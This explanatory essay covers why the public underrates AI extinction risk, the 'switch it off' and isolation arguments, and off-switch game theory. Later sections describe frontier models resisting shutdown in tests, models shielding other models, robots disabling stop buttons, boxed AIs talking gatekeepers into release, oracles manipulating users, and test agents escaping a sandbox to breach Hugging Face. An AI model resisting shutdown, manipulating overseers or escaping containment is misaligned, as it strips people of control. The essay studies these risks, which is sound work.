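In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky brought together several psychological explanations for the neglect of such risks in "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He used other people's findings about floods, seabirds and causes of death, rather than experiments of his own, to argue that the same errors would lead people to misjudge dangers to the whole species. Most writers who explain the neglect of AI risk still apply findings from other subjects in this way.

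The best-known research on how lay people judge risk suggests they would rank AI high. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Forty members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while 15 professional risk assessors put it 20th and motor vehicles first. In related studies people also rated the qualities of each hazard, and Slovic summarised the results in *Science* in 1987. The qualities formed two groups. One, which he called dread, combines catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and a lack of control. The other combines novelty, delayed effects and how little anyone knows about the hazard. Lay people's judgements of risk closely followed dread, while experts' judgements followed annual deaths.

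A machine takeover would be about as catastrophic, uncontrollable and new as a hazard can be. But Americans in GovAI's 2018 survey placed harm from AI among the less severe of the risks listed. Many of them were probably picturing a product they used or a household robot when they gave their ratings.

Two polls from early 2023 suggest that people's opinion of AI depends heavily on how they picture it. Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 per cent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities offered more answer options, and 48 per cent expected more good than harm. It suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile, though the samples and dates also differed. It also found that people's everyday worry about AI depended less on whether they expected extinction than on whether they expected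 AI to do more harm than good overall.

### Remembered examples

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In an experiment published in 1973, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words like "make", where K comes third. In a 1978 study of causes of death, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did. Diseases killed about 16 times as many, but newspapers report accidents more often.

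Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate all risks of human extinction because nobody can remember one happening. He compared them to residents of a flood plain who prepare only for floods as large as the largest they have seen.

British polls show the effect unusually clearly. In January 2022, 43 per cent of respondents to a YouGov poll chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61 per cent did, while the figures for other causes hardly changed. The effect can also wear off. According to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026), 46 per cent of Americans called terrorism the country's top problem a month after the attacks of September 2001, compared with under 1 per cent in August 2026.

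The invasion did make nuclear war more likely, so some of those Britons were responding sensibly to news. But a vivid example does not always raise concern. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most …* reports that 27 per cent of Britons chose a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction in 2016, and 30 per cent did in January 2022, after nearly two years of Covid-19. Covid showed people a pandemic, but one that almost everybody survived. A rogue program that makes the news might show people that loss of control is possible, or it might become the worst AI disaster they can imagine.

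The evidence for AI itself is only suggestive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings of 2023 and rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Jain found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Both patterns fit the theory, but also the simpler idea that people react to harm when it occurs.

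### Underestimating growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published experiments in which people extended series of growing numbers. One series, a pollution index, went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. If the pattern continues for another five years, the index reaches about 22,000. People guessed far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

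Suppose an AI program can finish office jobs that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After two years, or six doublings, the program will manage 64-hour jobs. Someone who notices only that the first four months added an hour, and assumes that every four months will add another, will expect 7-hour jobs. A 7-hour job is a day's work for a clerk, while a 64-hour job is more than a week and a half, so the lower forecast makes the danger seem less urgent.

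But the lower guess is wrong only if the doubling continues at the same pace. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before (four months, then eight, then sixteen), the program will manage jobs of about 6.7 hours after two years, very close to the guess of 7. Many trends in technology slow down, so distrusting a steep curve can be reasonable.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues, by analogy from number series, that this bias makes scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic. Studies of Americans in March 2020 provide better evidence. People underestimated how fast Covid infections would multiply, and those whom the researchers helped to correct the error supported social distancing more strongly. Surveys about AI fit the theory less well. The median American in GovAI's 2018 survey thought it slightly more likely than not that machines would be able to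 do nearly all human work within ten years, which suggests an expectation of fast progress. Many people seem to expect very capable machines but not a disaster.

### Large numbers and the end of humanity

A third line of research concerns how much people care about a disaster, rather than how likely they think it is. It might explain why people rank extinction below rent as a concern, but it can't explain why more people name nuclear war than AI as a cause of extinction, since everyone would die in either case.

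In a study that Yudkowsky cited, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their household would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average they offered $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. People seem to picture one bird in oil and decide how much to offer based on how that image makes them feel. If they do the same with human deaths, a danger to eight billion people may not feel much worse than a danger to a city.

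The study does not prove that people think 198,000 birds are worth $8 per household. Each group saw only one number, and people tend to notice quantity more when they can compare two amounts. A household also cannot offer a hundred times as much money.

In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judge human extinction. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and had participants compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone considers the third the worst. The question is whether the difference is larger between the first and second or between the second and third. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was far larger, because extinction also prevents all the generations that could have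 followed.

Fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with him. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three quarters when the scenario gave the survivors' descendants an extremely good future. So most people did not reject Parfit's reason when it came up. They had been thinking about the people who would die, and by that measure they were right, since the first 80 per cent of humanity is 6.4 billion people and the remaining 20 per cent is 1.6 billion. They also thought that society should prevent extinction. Schubert and colleagues did not ask about AI, but their result suggests that many people weigh a warning of extinction as they would a warning of any other enormous disaster.

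### Avoiding thoughts of death

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also proposes that people push warnings of extinction away because they can't bear to think about dying. It draws on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world. In a classic 1989 experiment, 22 municipal judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

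This only weakly supports a claim about AI. The judges punished somebody more harshly, but they had received no warning that they could ignore. Seventeen laboratories repeated another well-known experiment on the theory, with 1,550 participants, and found no effect.

The explanation also fits the polls badly. Nuclear war involves at least as much death as an AI takeover, and people readily name it as a danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* answers that people know nuclear destruction from Hiroshima and from memories of bombed cities. That may well be true, but it explains the difference by remembered examples rather than hidden fear. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 52 per cent of Americans said that thinking about the end of the world made them neither scared nor excited. They may be hiding their fear from themselves, but if calm counts as evidence of fear, it is hard to see what would count against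 the theory.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Many people who hear about AI risk reply that they already have enough to worry about. Psychologists have a theory, the "finite pool of worry", that concern about one danger leaves less for others. Elke Weber applied it to climate change in 2006, citing a study of Argentine farmers whose concerns about climate and about politics moved in opposite directions.

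The pandemic was a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that Covid had reduced their concern about climate change. The British extinction polls fit this finding, since nuclear war gained 18 points in 2022 and climate change lost one. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the idea on AI in experiments with over 10,000 people, and found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about AI's present harms. They did not test whether worrying about rent makes people worry less about AI.

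When a poll limits how many issues people can choose, a rise in one pushes out others, even if people are no less worried about them. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) reports on a poll in which voters chose three issues out of 21. Inflation had gained nine points since March, and each voter who newly chose it had to drop something else. Thirteen per cent chose the national debt, in a year when the government borrowed about $2 trillion. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, explained that everyone feels prices, while debt is more abstract. AI risk is abstract too, so voters who leave it out aren't necessarily making an error specific to AI.

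### The case for putting other problems first

"Other problems matter more" was also the most common reason people gave for rejecting the 2023 warning, and people can hold this view without any of these biases. Ruth can see that her rent has gone up, and she knows roughly what a government could do about hospital waiting times, but she doesn't know what it could do about superintelligent machines. Specialists disagree about that too. Voting or spending money to reduce a present harm has a fairly predictable result. If she thinks the danger is real but can't tell whether any policy would reduce it, it is sensible for her to rank it below other problems.

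People also have good reason to distrust dramatic predictions. Some Christians had predicted that the Rapture, in which God takes believers to heaven, would happen on 23 September 2025. When YouGov asked Americans a few days later about people who predict when the world will end, 1 per cent called them mostly accurate and 49 per cent thought them liars or mentally unstable. Forecasts about AI have often failed too, as Simon's about chess did. This record justifies some doubt, but the failure of past extinction predictions is limited evidence, because anyone alive to check them will find that they have all failed, however dangerous the world is. Predictions of smaller events are a fairer test of a forecaster, because people will be alive to check them whether they prove right or wrong.

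Expert disagreement gives Ruth a reason to hold her opinion tentatively, but it does not support the public's ranking of the causes of extinction. In the 2022 study, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent from AI and 0.074 per cent from nuclear war. The specialists put it at 3 per cent from AI and 0.55 per cent from nuclear war. Both groups therefore thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, although the superforecasters were very sceptical about the danger.

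The superforecasters ranked the risks differently for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, putting nuclear war at 4 per cent and AI at about 2. Many people who name nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction may be answering the easier question of which catastrophe is most likely to happen. Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in which 46 per cent expected a nuclear war involving the United States within ten years. Nuclear missiles already exist and people can picture them being launched, whereas extinction through AI requires machines that nobody has built yet.

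Even if other problems should come first, that does not justify ignoring AI. A government can run hospitals and also pay a few hundred AI inspectors, much as it pays astronomers to look for asteroids. Most Americans seem to see no contradiction between ranking AI below other dangers and acting on it. In the April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 4 per cent named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but an estimated 51 per cent supported a pause in some AI research and 25 per cent opposed it.

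## Just switch it off: the argument and its tests

Some people dismiss the risk from AI before comparing it with worries such as nuclear war or rent, because they assume that somebody could switch a dangerous machine off. Barack Obama joked in a 2016 interview with *Wired* that somebody should stay close to the power cord. In 2023, one respondent to Rethink Priorities could not see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". LeCun's point about survival instincts is a more technical version of this argument, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with him for it.

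The argument has several strengths. The most capable AI models run on scarce, expensive chips in large data centres, and people own those buildings, pay for the electricity and control access. A system that needs racks of special chips can run in far fewer places than a virus, which can run on an old laptop. Companies routinely restart and withdraw AI models, and no company is publicly known to have tried and failed to stop a system on its own machines. Anyone who predicts that the switch will fail is predicting something new and ought to explain how it would happen.

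A switch only cuts the power. To prevent a disaster with it, people have to notice the danger, agree to act, reach every copy of the system and accept losing whatever the system was doing for them. Even if each step is fairly reliable, the whole plan can be unreliable. If each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would work only about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real steps are not independent and people can often try again after a failure.

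### How the four steps can fail

Wiener warned in 1960 that people might not know until too late when to turn a machine off, and this has already happened with ordinary software. In 1999 Britain's Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon. Its errors made money seem to vanish from branches, and for years the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran those branches. Managers could have switched Horizon off, but they saw no reason to because they blamed theft rather than a software fault. If an AI did work that was too complicated or too plentiful for people to check, its faults could go unnoticed in the same way, even if the AI wasn't trying to hide them.

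Even people who know that something is wrong with a system may not switch it off. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

Hesitation of this kind can be rational for a company and still bad for everyone else. For example, engineers might see a one-in-ten chance that their AI is about to cause £1 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay £200 million. Shutting the system down for a day to check would cost the company £30 million, but its expected loss from carrying on is only £20 million, so it carries on. The public would want it to stop, because the total expected loss is £100 million.

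The third step depends on where the copies are. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which people could stop a system: controlling access to the chips, restricting or withdrawing the model, and cutting the data centre's power and network connections. A company that runs its model only on its own computers can cut off every customer quickly. But some developers publish their models' weights for anybody to download, and they cannot recall those copies, which are on separate machines belonging to other people. Keeping a system isolated from networks would make it easier to find every copy, but would also make it less useful.

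An accident in 1988 shows how this step can fail and how people can recover. Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, and it spread much faster than he had intended. He and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the program had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help much. Administrators still cleaned up thousands of machines within days, because the program was simple and did not change its methods when they found it.

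Finally, people may know which machine to turn off but be unable to do without it. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2024, when Parliament quashed the convictions that rested on it. Thousands of branches needed some system in order to trade, and no replacement was ready. A hospital that had let an AI plan its operations and order its drugs for ten years would have the same difficulty, especially if the staff who used to do this work had left.

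None of these failures requires a machine that wants anything, so people can do a good deal about them with ordinary precautions. A company can give a named engineer the authority to stop a system without asking the sales department, keep a register of copies, and rehearse shutdowns the way schools hold fire drills. A hospital can keep a manual procedure and make its staff practise it. "Just switch it off" is a sensible policy if it means that organisations should take these precautions, but having a plug to pull doesn't make them unnecessary.

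### Why a machine might resist

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine won't resist being switched off, as LeCun expects of any machine without a survival instinct. Russell's coffee robot was a reply to LeCun, but the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already described self-preservation as an instrumental goal in 2008.

Suppose the only goal of Russell's robot is to fetch coffee. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has a 95 per cent chance of success, because somebody might turn it off on the way. If it disables the switch, its chance rises to 99 per cent, so it disables the switch. The same calculation works for a robot that delivers parcels or washes dishes. Bostrom stated the general version in 2012, writing that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

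A 2017 video on the YouTube channel Computerphile introduced many people outside the field to the "stop button" problem. Its presenter, Robert Miles, imagines a robot on its way to make tea, with a baby in its path. The robot's owner rushes to press the stop button, but the robot fends her off because being stopped would prevent it from making tea. Miles then tries the obvious fix of making the robot value a press of the button as highly as the tea, but the robot presses the button itself because that is easier than making tea. Nate Soares and colleagues had found much the same in a 2015 mathematical study. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach could at best produce a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

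The video is good popular science because it gives viewers a mechanism they can check for themselves, without showing a metal skull. But like Russell's example, it relies on an imagined robot that pursues a single goal regardless of the consequences, and real systems may not be like that. One AI expert surveyed by Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* wrote that language models, the technology behind chatbots, "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". A chatbot does sit idle between questions, but companies now also sell agents that work through long tasks on their own, and these agents have a goal until the task ends.

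In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds two gaps in the argument from instrumental goals. The argument shows that staying on would help with some goal the machine has, but a machine may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. If the coffee robot gets 10 points for coffee and loses 1 point for tampering with its switch, raising its chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent is worth only 0.4 points, so it leaves the switch alone. But if its owner is certain to turn it off, tampering raises the chance from zero to 99 per cent, which is worth 9.9 points, so the robot tampers. The outcome depends on which goals the machine has and how much each one counts, and the general argument specifies neither.

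The other gap concerns the size of the harm. Anyone who uses the argument to warn of extinction has to show that machines would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would be terrible for many goals, such as serving coffee, which requires customers.

These are good objections to treating the argument as a proof. They are less comforting to anyone building the machine, because they depend on it having learned to respect people's wishes and give them enough weight. The main dispute is whether developers can reliably teach it to do that. A machine could also resist shutdown and seriously damage a company or a city without threatening the human species.

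Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make the argument more rigorous with mathematics. They considered a machine in a situation that its training did not cover, where it can either shut down or move to one of several other states to which it can keep returning. They assumed that, after training, every goal that fits the training data is equally likely. For each goal that favours shutdown, swapping the value of shutting down with the value of one of the other states gives an equally likely goal that favours staying on. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutdown.

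Thorstad rejects the assumption. He writes that if it were true, a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing an unattended albino snake. Current models carry lessons over to new cases fairly well. But they can also carry over the wrong lesson, as the program that ignored the moved coin did, so a developer would still have to test whether this lesson had carried over correctly.

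Elliott Thornley proved a different theorem in 2024, about a machine with consistent preferences that depend only on the final outcome, not on whether it has tampered with its shutdown button. Such a machine will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects a better result from staying on, and will press the button itself if it expects a better result from being off. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down might affect a machine the way a command affects his dog. The dog likes to pick things up on walks and would rather eat them than not, but he drops them when asked because, once he has heard the command, he also prefers obeying to disobeying. The request also gives the machine information, because people who urgently want it to stop have probably seen something wrong.

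### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had worked out that second idea mathematically in 2016. Their model has one human and one robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is not certain what that is. It can carry out a planned action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

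Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows her own interests perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so a robot that maximizes the expected value to the human keeps its off switch working.

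People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is now worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this falls to 2, the value of acting at once, and beyond that point the robot does better by ignoring her. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its action loses patience much sooner:

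| What the robot does | Robot 60% sure | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without waiting | 2 | 9 |
| Waits, human never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waits, human errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 9 |
| Waits, human errs 20% of the time | 4 | 7.5 |
| Waits, human errs 40% of the time | 2 | 5.5 |

With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting has reason to wait for the human only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. The constant error rate is a simplification, since in the original model people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

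Sometimes people would not want a machine to wait for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a very capable machine might come to treat all of us like toddlers. It might be right about how often we make mistakes, and people might still want to keep the switch.

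The model is encouraging, but it depends on several assumptions. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, which is already what developers are trying to achieve. The human has some idea of what the robot is about to do and chooses at least roughly in her own interest. The game lasts only one move, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

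Uncertainty can also make a robot less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in which a robot that is too sure resists an irrational human, while one that is too unsure wastes the human's time. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot lost more of its usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. Customers who want a machine that gets on with the job will dislike one that keeps asking, so competition may push makers towards building overconfident machines.

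A newer method has a similar drawback. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple programs not to favor long runs over short ones. The programs collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to get more time. An ordinary program presses the button whenever the extra time will bring in more coins. Cullen's programs chose more or less at random between a short run and a long one, and did well within whichever they got. The training left them with no incentive to prolong their own operation, but they also missed coins that they could have collected by carrying on. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and argues that people should find out how serious the problem is before they accept it. That is reasonable for a program that collects coins, but the case for accepting the loss is stronger for a system that its owners might one day be unable to stop.

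### What critics make of the shutdown tests

In tests since 2025, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports large differences between models. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggested that they might be developing a "survival drive". But in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers studied the reasoning of the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was mistakenly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it stopped resisting.

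This explanation undermines the headline but not Russell's argument, since the coffee robot has no survival drive either and resists only to finish its task. It does count against the idea that such behaviour is hard to prevent in current models, because a clear sentence was often enough to prevent it. Google has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but others can easily check the result.

Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The study he considers most comprehensive covered one kind of task, and continuing that task would have caused no significant harm. The study therefore does not show what a model would do if people asked it to stop in the middle of a disaster. After the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining resistance.

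These points are fair, but the lack of real stakes limits the reassuring results as much as the worrying ones. A model that accepts shutdown when little is at stake might not accept it when more is. The wording of the instructions is also unlikely to explain everything. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind noted that businesses almost never use the kind of goal-stressing language that had appeared in safety tests. But Dawn Song, whose team later found that models protected other models from shutdown, told the magazine that her team's instructions contained no such language.

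### Wanting an off switch and believing in one

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, and 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6 per cent disagreed. Agreement was 88 per cent among Democrats, 83 per cent among Republicans and 74 per cent among voters under 35.

The poll doesn't show that Americans have stopped believing they can simply pull the plug. People can support a safeguard that they think already exists, just as nearly every driver would agree that cars should have working brakes. Ruth's neighbour, who considers the whole danger science fiction, could agree with the statement because he assumes that every computer has a switch and sees no reason to remove it. Ruth could agree because she fears that nobody has built one that works. The institute would count both in the 86 per cent,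 although only he is using the switch as a reason not to worry.

To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask whether people could turn off a dangerous AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a similar statement, that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. But participants saw it only after reading about AI, and the published results combine it with two other statements, so the study provides no baseline figure for this belief.

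The statement in the institute's poll was also very easy to accept. It did not specify how the switch would work, who would control it or what it would cost. In many other questions, the institute made voters choose between two approaches to AI, and 62 to 78 per cent chose the stricter one. Voters might be less enthusiastic about the switch if they read that a machine with a reliable one could be slower or less useful, as the off-switch game suggests.

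The institute describes its research as independent, but it also campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, and it wrote the questions itself. It did publish the full wording, and when it had YouGov repeat some of the questions in 2023, the results were similar. This is some reassurance about the institute's sample, which came from volunteers on online panels, but it doesn't show that the questions were neutral, because YouGov used the same ones. Still, a margin of 80 points is far too large for any plausible error in the sample to explain.

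Experts also disagree about whether the switch would work. Field asked AI researchers and engineers whether they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35 per cent did. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems that become more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Instrumental convergence is the technical term for Bostrom's point about intermediate aims, the main argument against the claim.

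Field may be right that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments, rather than because they have considered and rejected them, but his evidence is thin. He invited 1,090 people and 111 replied. Only about 25 of them knew scalable oversight well, so the 15 per cent who agreed with the claim are about four people. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship programme, and they rejected the claim almost unanimously. If all ten knew the term and none agreed, then about a quarter of the other well-informed respondents agreed, which is much closer to 41 per cent.

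The influence could also run the other way, since people who doubt the off switch have more reason to read about alternatives to it. Knowing a subject's vocabulary also doesn't make someone right about it, as astrologers know far more astrological terms than astronomers do. Field also asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One expert answered "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", while another named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humanity.

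## Keep it locked in: isolation as an answer

An off switch works only if somebody presses it in time. A more cautious proposal is to isolate a dangerous AI from the start, on a computer with no network connection and no control over any equipment. It could only put words on a screen. People could study it for as long as they liked and release it only if they became sure it was safe.

Isolation is attractive because nobody first has to solve the harder problem of giving a machine the right goals. A machine that can't reach anything can't do much to pursue its goals. Isolation also seems to remove Wiener's worry about time, because a slow human critic can take years to review a machine's plans if the machine has to wait for him.

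Isolating an AI also resembles what laboratories already do with the Ebola virus. They keep it behind airlocks and air filters, where scientists can study it without first having to make it harmless. The barriers are layered, so one torn glove rarely infects anybody, but they sometimes fail. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, died of the disease in 1978, and investigators have never agreed on how the virus reached her.

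The comparison between an isolated AI and a virus sealed in a laboratory is weak in two respects. Laboratory engineers mainly have to prevent accidents, because a virus doesn't try to escape, but a capable AI might search for a way out. People also build AI in order to use what it produces. An isolated AI might be as safe as a frozen virus if nobody ever acted on its answers, but no company would spend billions on an AI that nobody could use.

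### The gatekeeper conversations

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky often heard the proposal to keep an AI isolated. He replied that a machine much cleverer than people would persuade its guard to release it. When others answered that nothing it said could persuade them, he offered to play the part of the machine himself.

Yudkowsky describes the arrangement on his website. He and a "gatekeeper" typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. Nathan Russell, the gatekeeper in March 2002, would have received $10 for keeping the AI in, and David McFadzean would have received $20 that July, but both let it out.

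The players agreed to keep the conversations secret. In a mailing-list post that month, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he didn't want people to read the transcript and say, "I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He had a point, since a trick looks easy to resist once somebody has explained it. But the secrecy prevents anyone from judging whether his arguments would work on a trained guard. Russell and McFadzean knew that no real machine would get out, and they had very little money at stake.

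Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered thousands of dollars. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he writes that he won the first and lost the other two. The higher stakes may have made these gatekeepers more stubborn, but he also thought that, unlike the first two, they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that nothing could persuade them. Five games are too few to separate these explanations, and Yudkowsky called the original results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

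In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, a human playing the AI persuaded two people to release it, though neither had been able to imagine what would persuade them. "I would just say no" is therefore a poor basis for a security plan. A laboratory could do better by requiring three signatures for a release, keeping conversations short and giving the person at the keyboard no means of releasing the AI. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers, but left that to others.

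His rules also restricted the AI, which won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily agreed to release it. It couldn't win by tricking him into typing the words, or by getting him to accept a blueprint that a real machine could have used to escape. The games tested only persuasion, but a real system might escape without anyone agreeing to release it.

### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a milder form of isolation, in which an "Oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but still potentially dangerous.

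An oracle's answer can do harm by changing the thing it describes. Suppose developers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, and a regulator asks it whether a certain bank will fail this month. The bank is fairly healthy, so "no" has a 90 per cent chance of being right. But if the oracle answers "yes" and the news gets out, customers will withdraw their money, and "yes" will then have a 99 per cent chance of being right. The oracle therefore has an incentive to give the answer that ruins the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles would have some incentive of this kind to manipulate their users.

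They propose two remedies. The first is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. A random device might hide one answer in twenty, and the developers would later compare the hidden answers with what happened. People would read the other nineteen, but the oracle would get no reward for them. Its best policy is then to answer as if nobody will read the answer, which in the bank example means answering "no". This works only where people can eventually find out the truth, and it doesn't suit questions about what would happen if people followed the oracle's advice.

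The other remedy is to make the oracle choose from a short list. Choosing one of eight answers conveys three bits of information, while a page of prose conveys about 2,000, which leaves far more room for manipulation. But the oracle could still ruin the bank with one word, so somebody also has to make sure that every answer on the list is harmless.

### A medical adviser in a locked room

Any system is useful to the extent that its output affects the world, and any output that affects the world can also do harm.

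Imagine that a hospital keeps an AI adviser in a locked room with no network. A clerk carries in the records of 200 patients a day and carries out printed recommendations. The doctors have found the advice excellent and follow it 95 per cent of the time, so even without a body, the adviser in practice determines how the hospital treats 190 patients a day.

Suppose that one recommendation in 500 is harmful, either because of a fault or because the adviser has learned the wrong goal. That amounts to two harmful recommendations every five days. If a doctor needs half an hour to work through a case independently, checking all 200 takes 100 hours a day, the full-time work of twelve or thirteen doctors, and the hospital gains little from having the machine. Checking one case in ten takes only ten hours, but nine out of ten harmful recommendations will get past the check. The hospital could remove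 the danger by ignoring the adviser, but it would then lose all the benefit.

Some advice is much easier to check than to produce. If the adviser suggests a rare infection that no doctor had considered, a cheap blood test may settle the matter. Isolation is most valuable for answers like this, such as a mathematical proof that a separate program can verify. It helps much less with a recommendation to take a drug for ten years, since the harm might not appear until the tenth year.

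### Companies connect their systems

Companies began to sell AI systems connected to other software while researchers were discussing how to isolate them. In March 2023, the day after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT search the web and use other companies' software, for example to order groceries. Customers had good reason to want these connections, because a chatbot without them can't look up this morning's train times, and its user has to copy every suggestion into another program by hand. Companies later sold agents that could work with a customer's email, files and code.

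People who assume an AI is safe because it can only talk are therefore describing a kind of system that fewer and fewer customers use. Companies still relied on isolation when they tested models, especially for dangerous abilities, but in July 2026 it failed there too.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into some of its systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quoted the company's description of an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It did not name the owner of the attacking agents.

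Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models had got out of a test environment that the company described as "highly isolated".

Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how slowly OpenAI discovered its role in the attack. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

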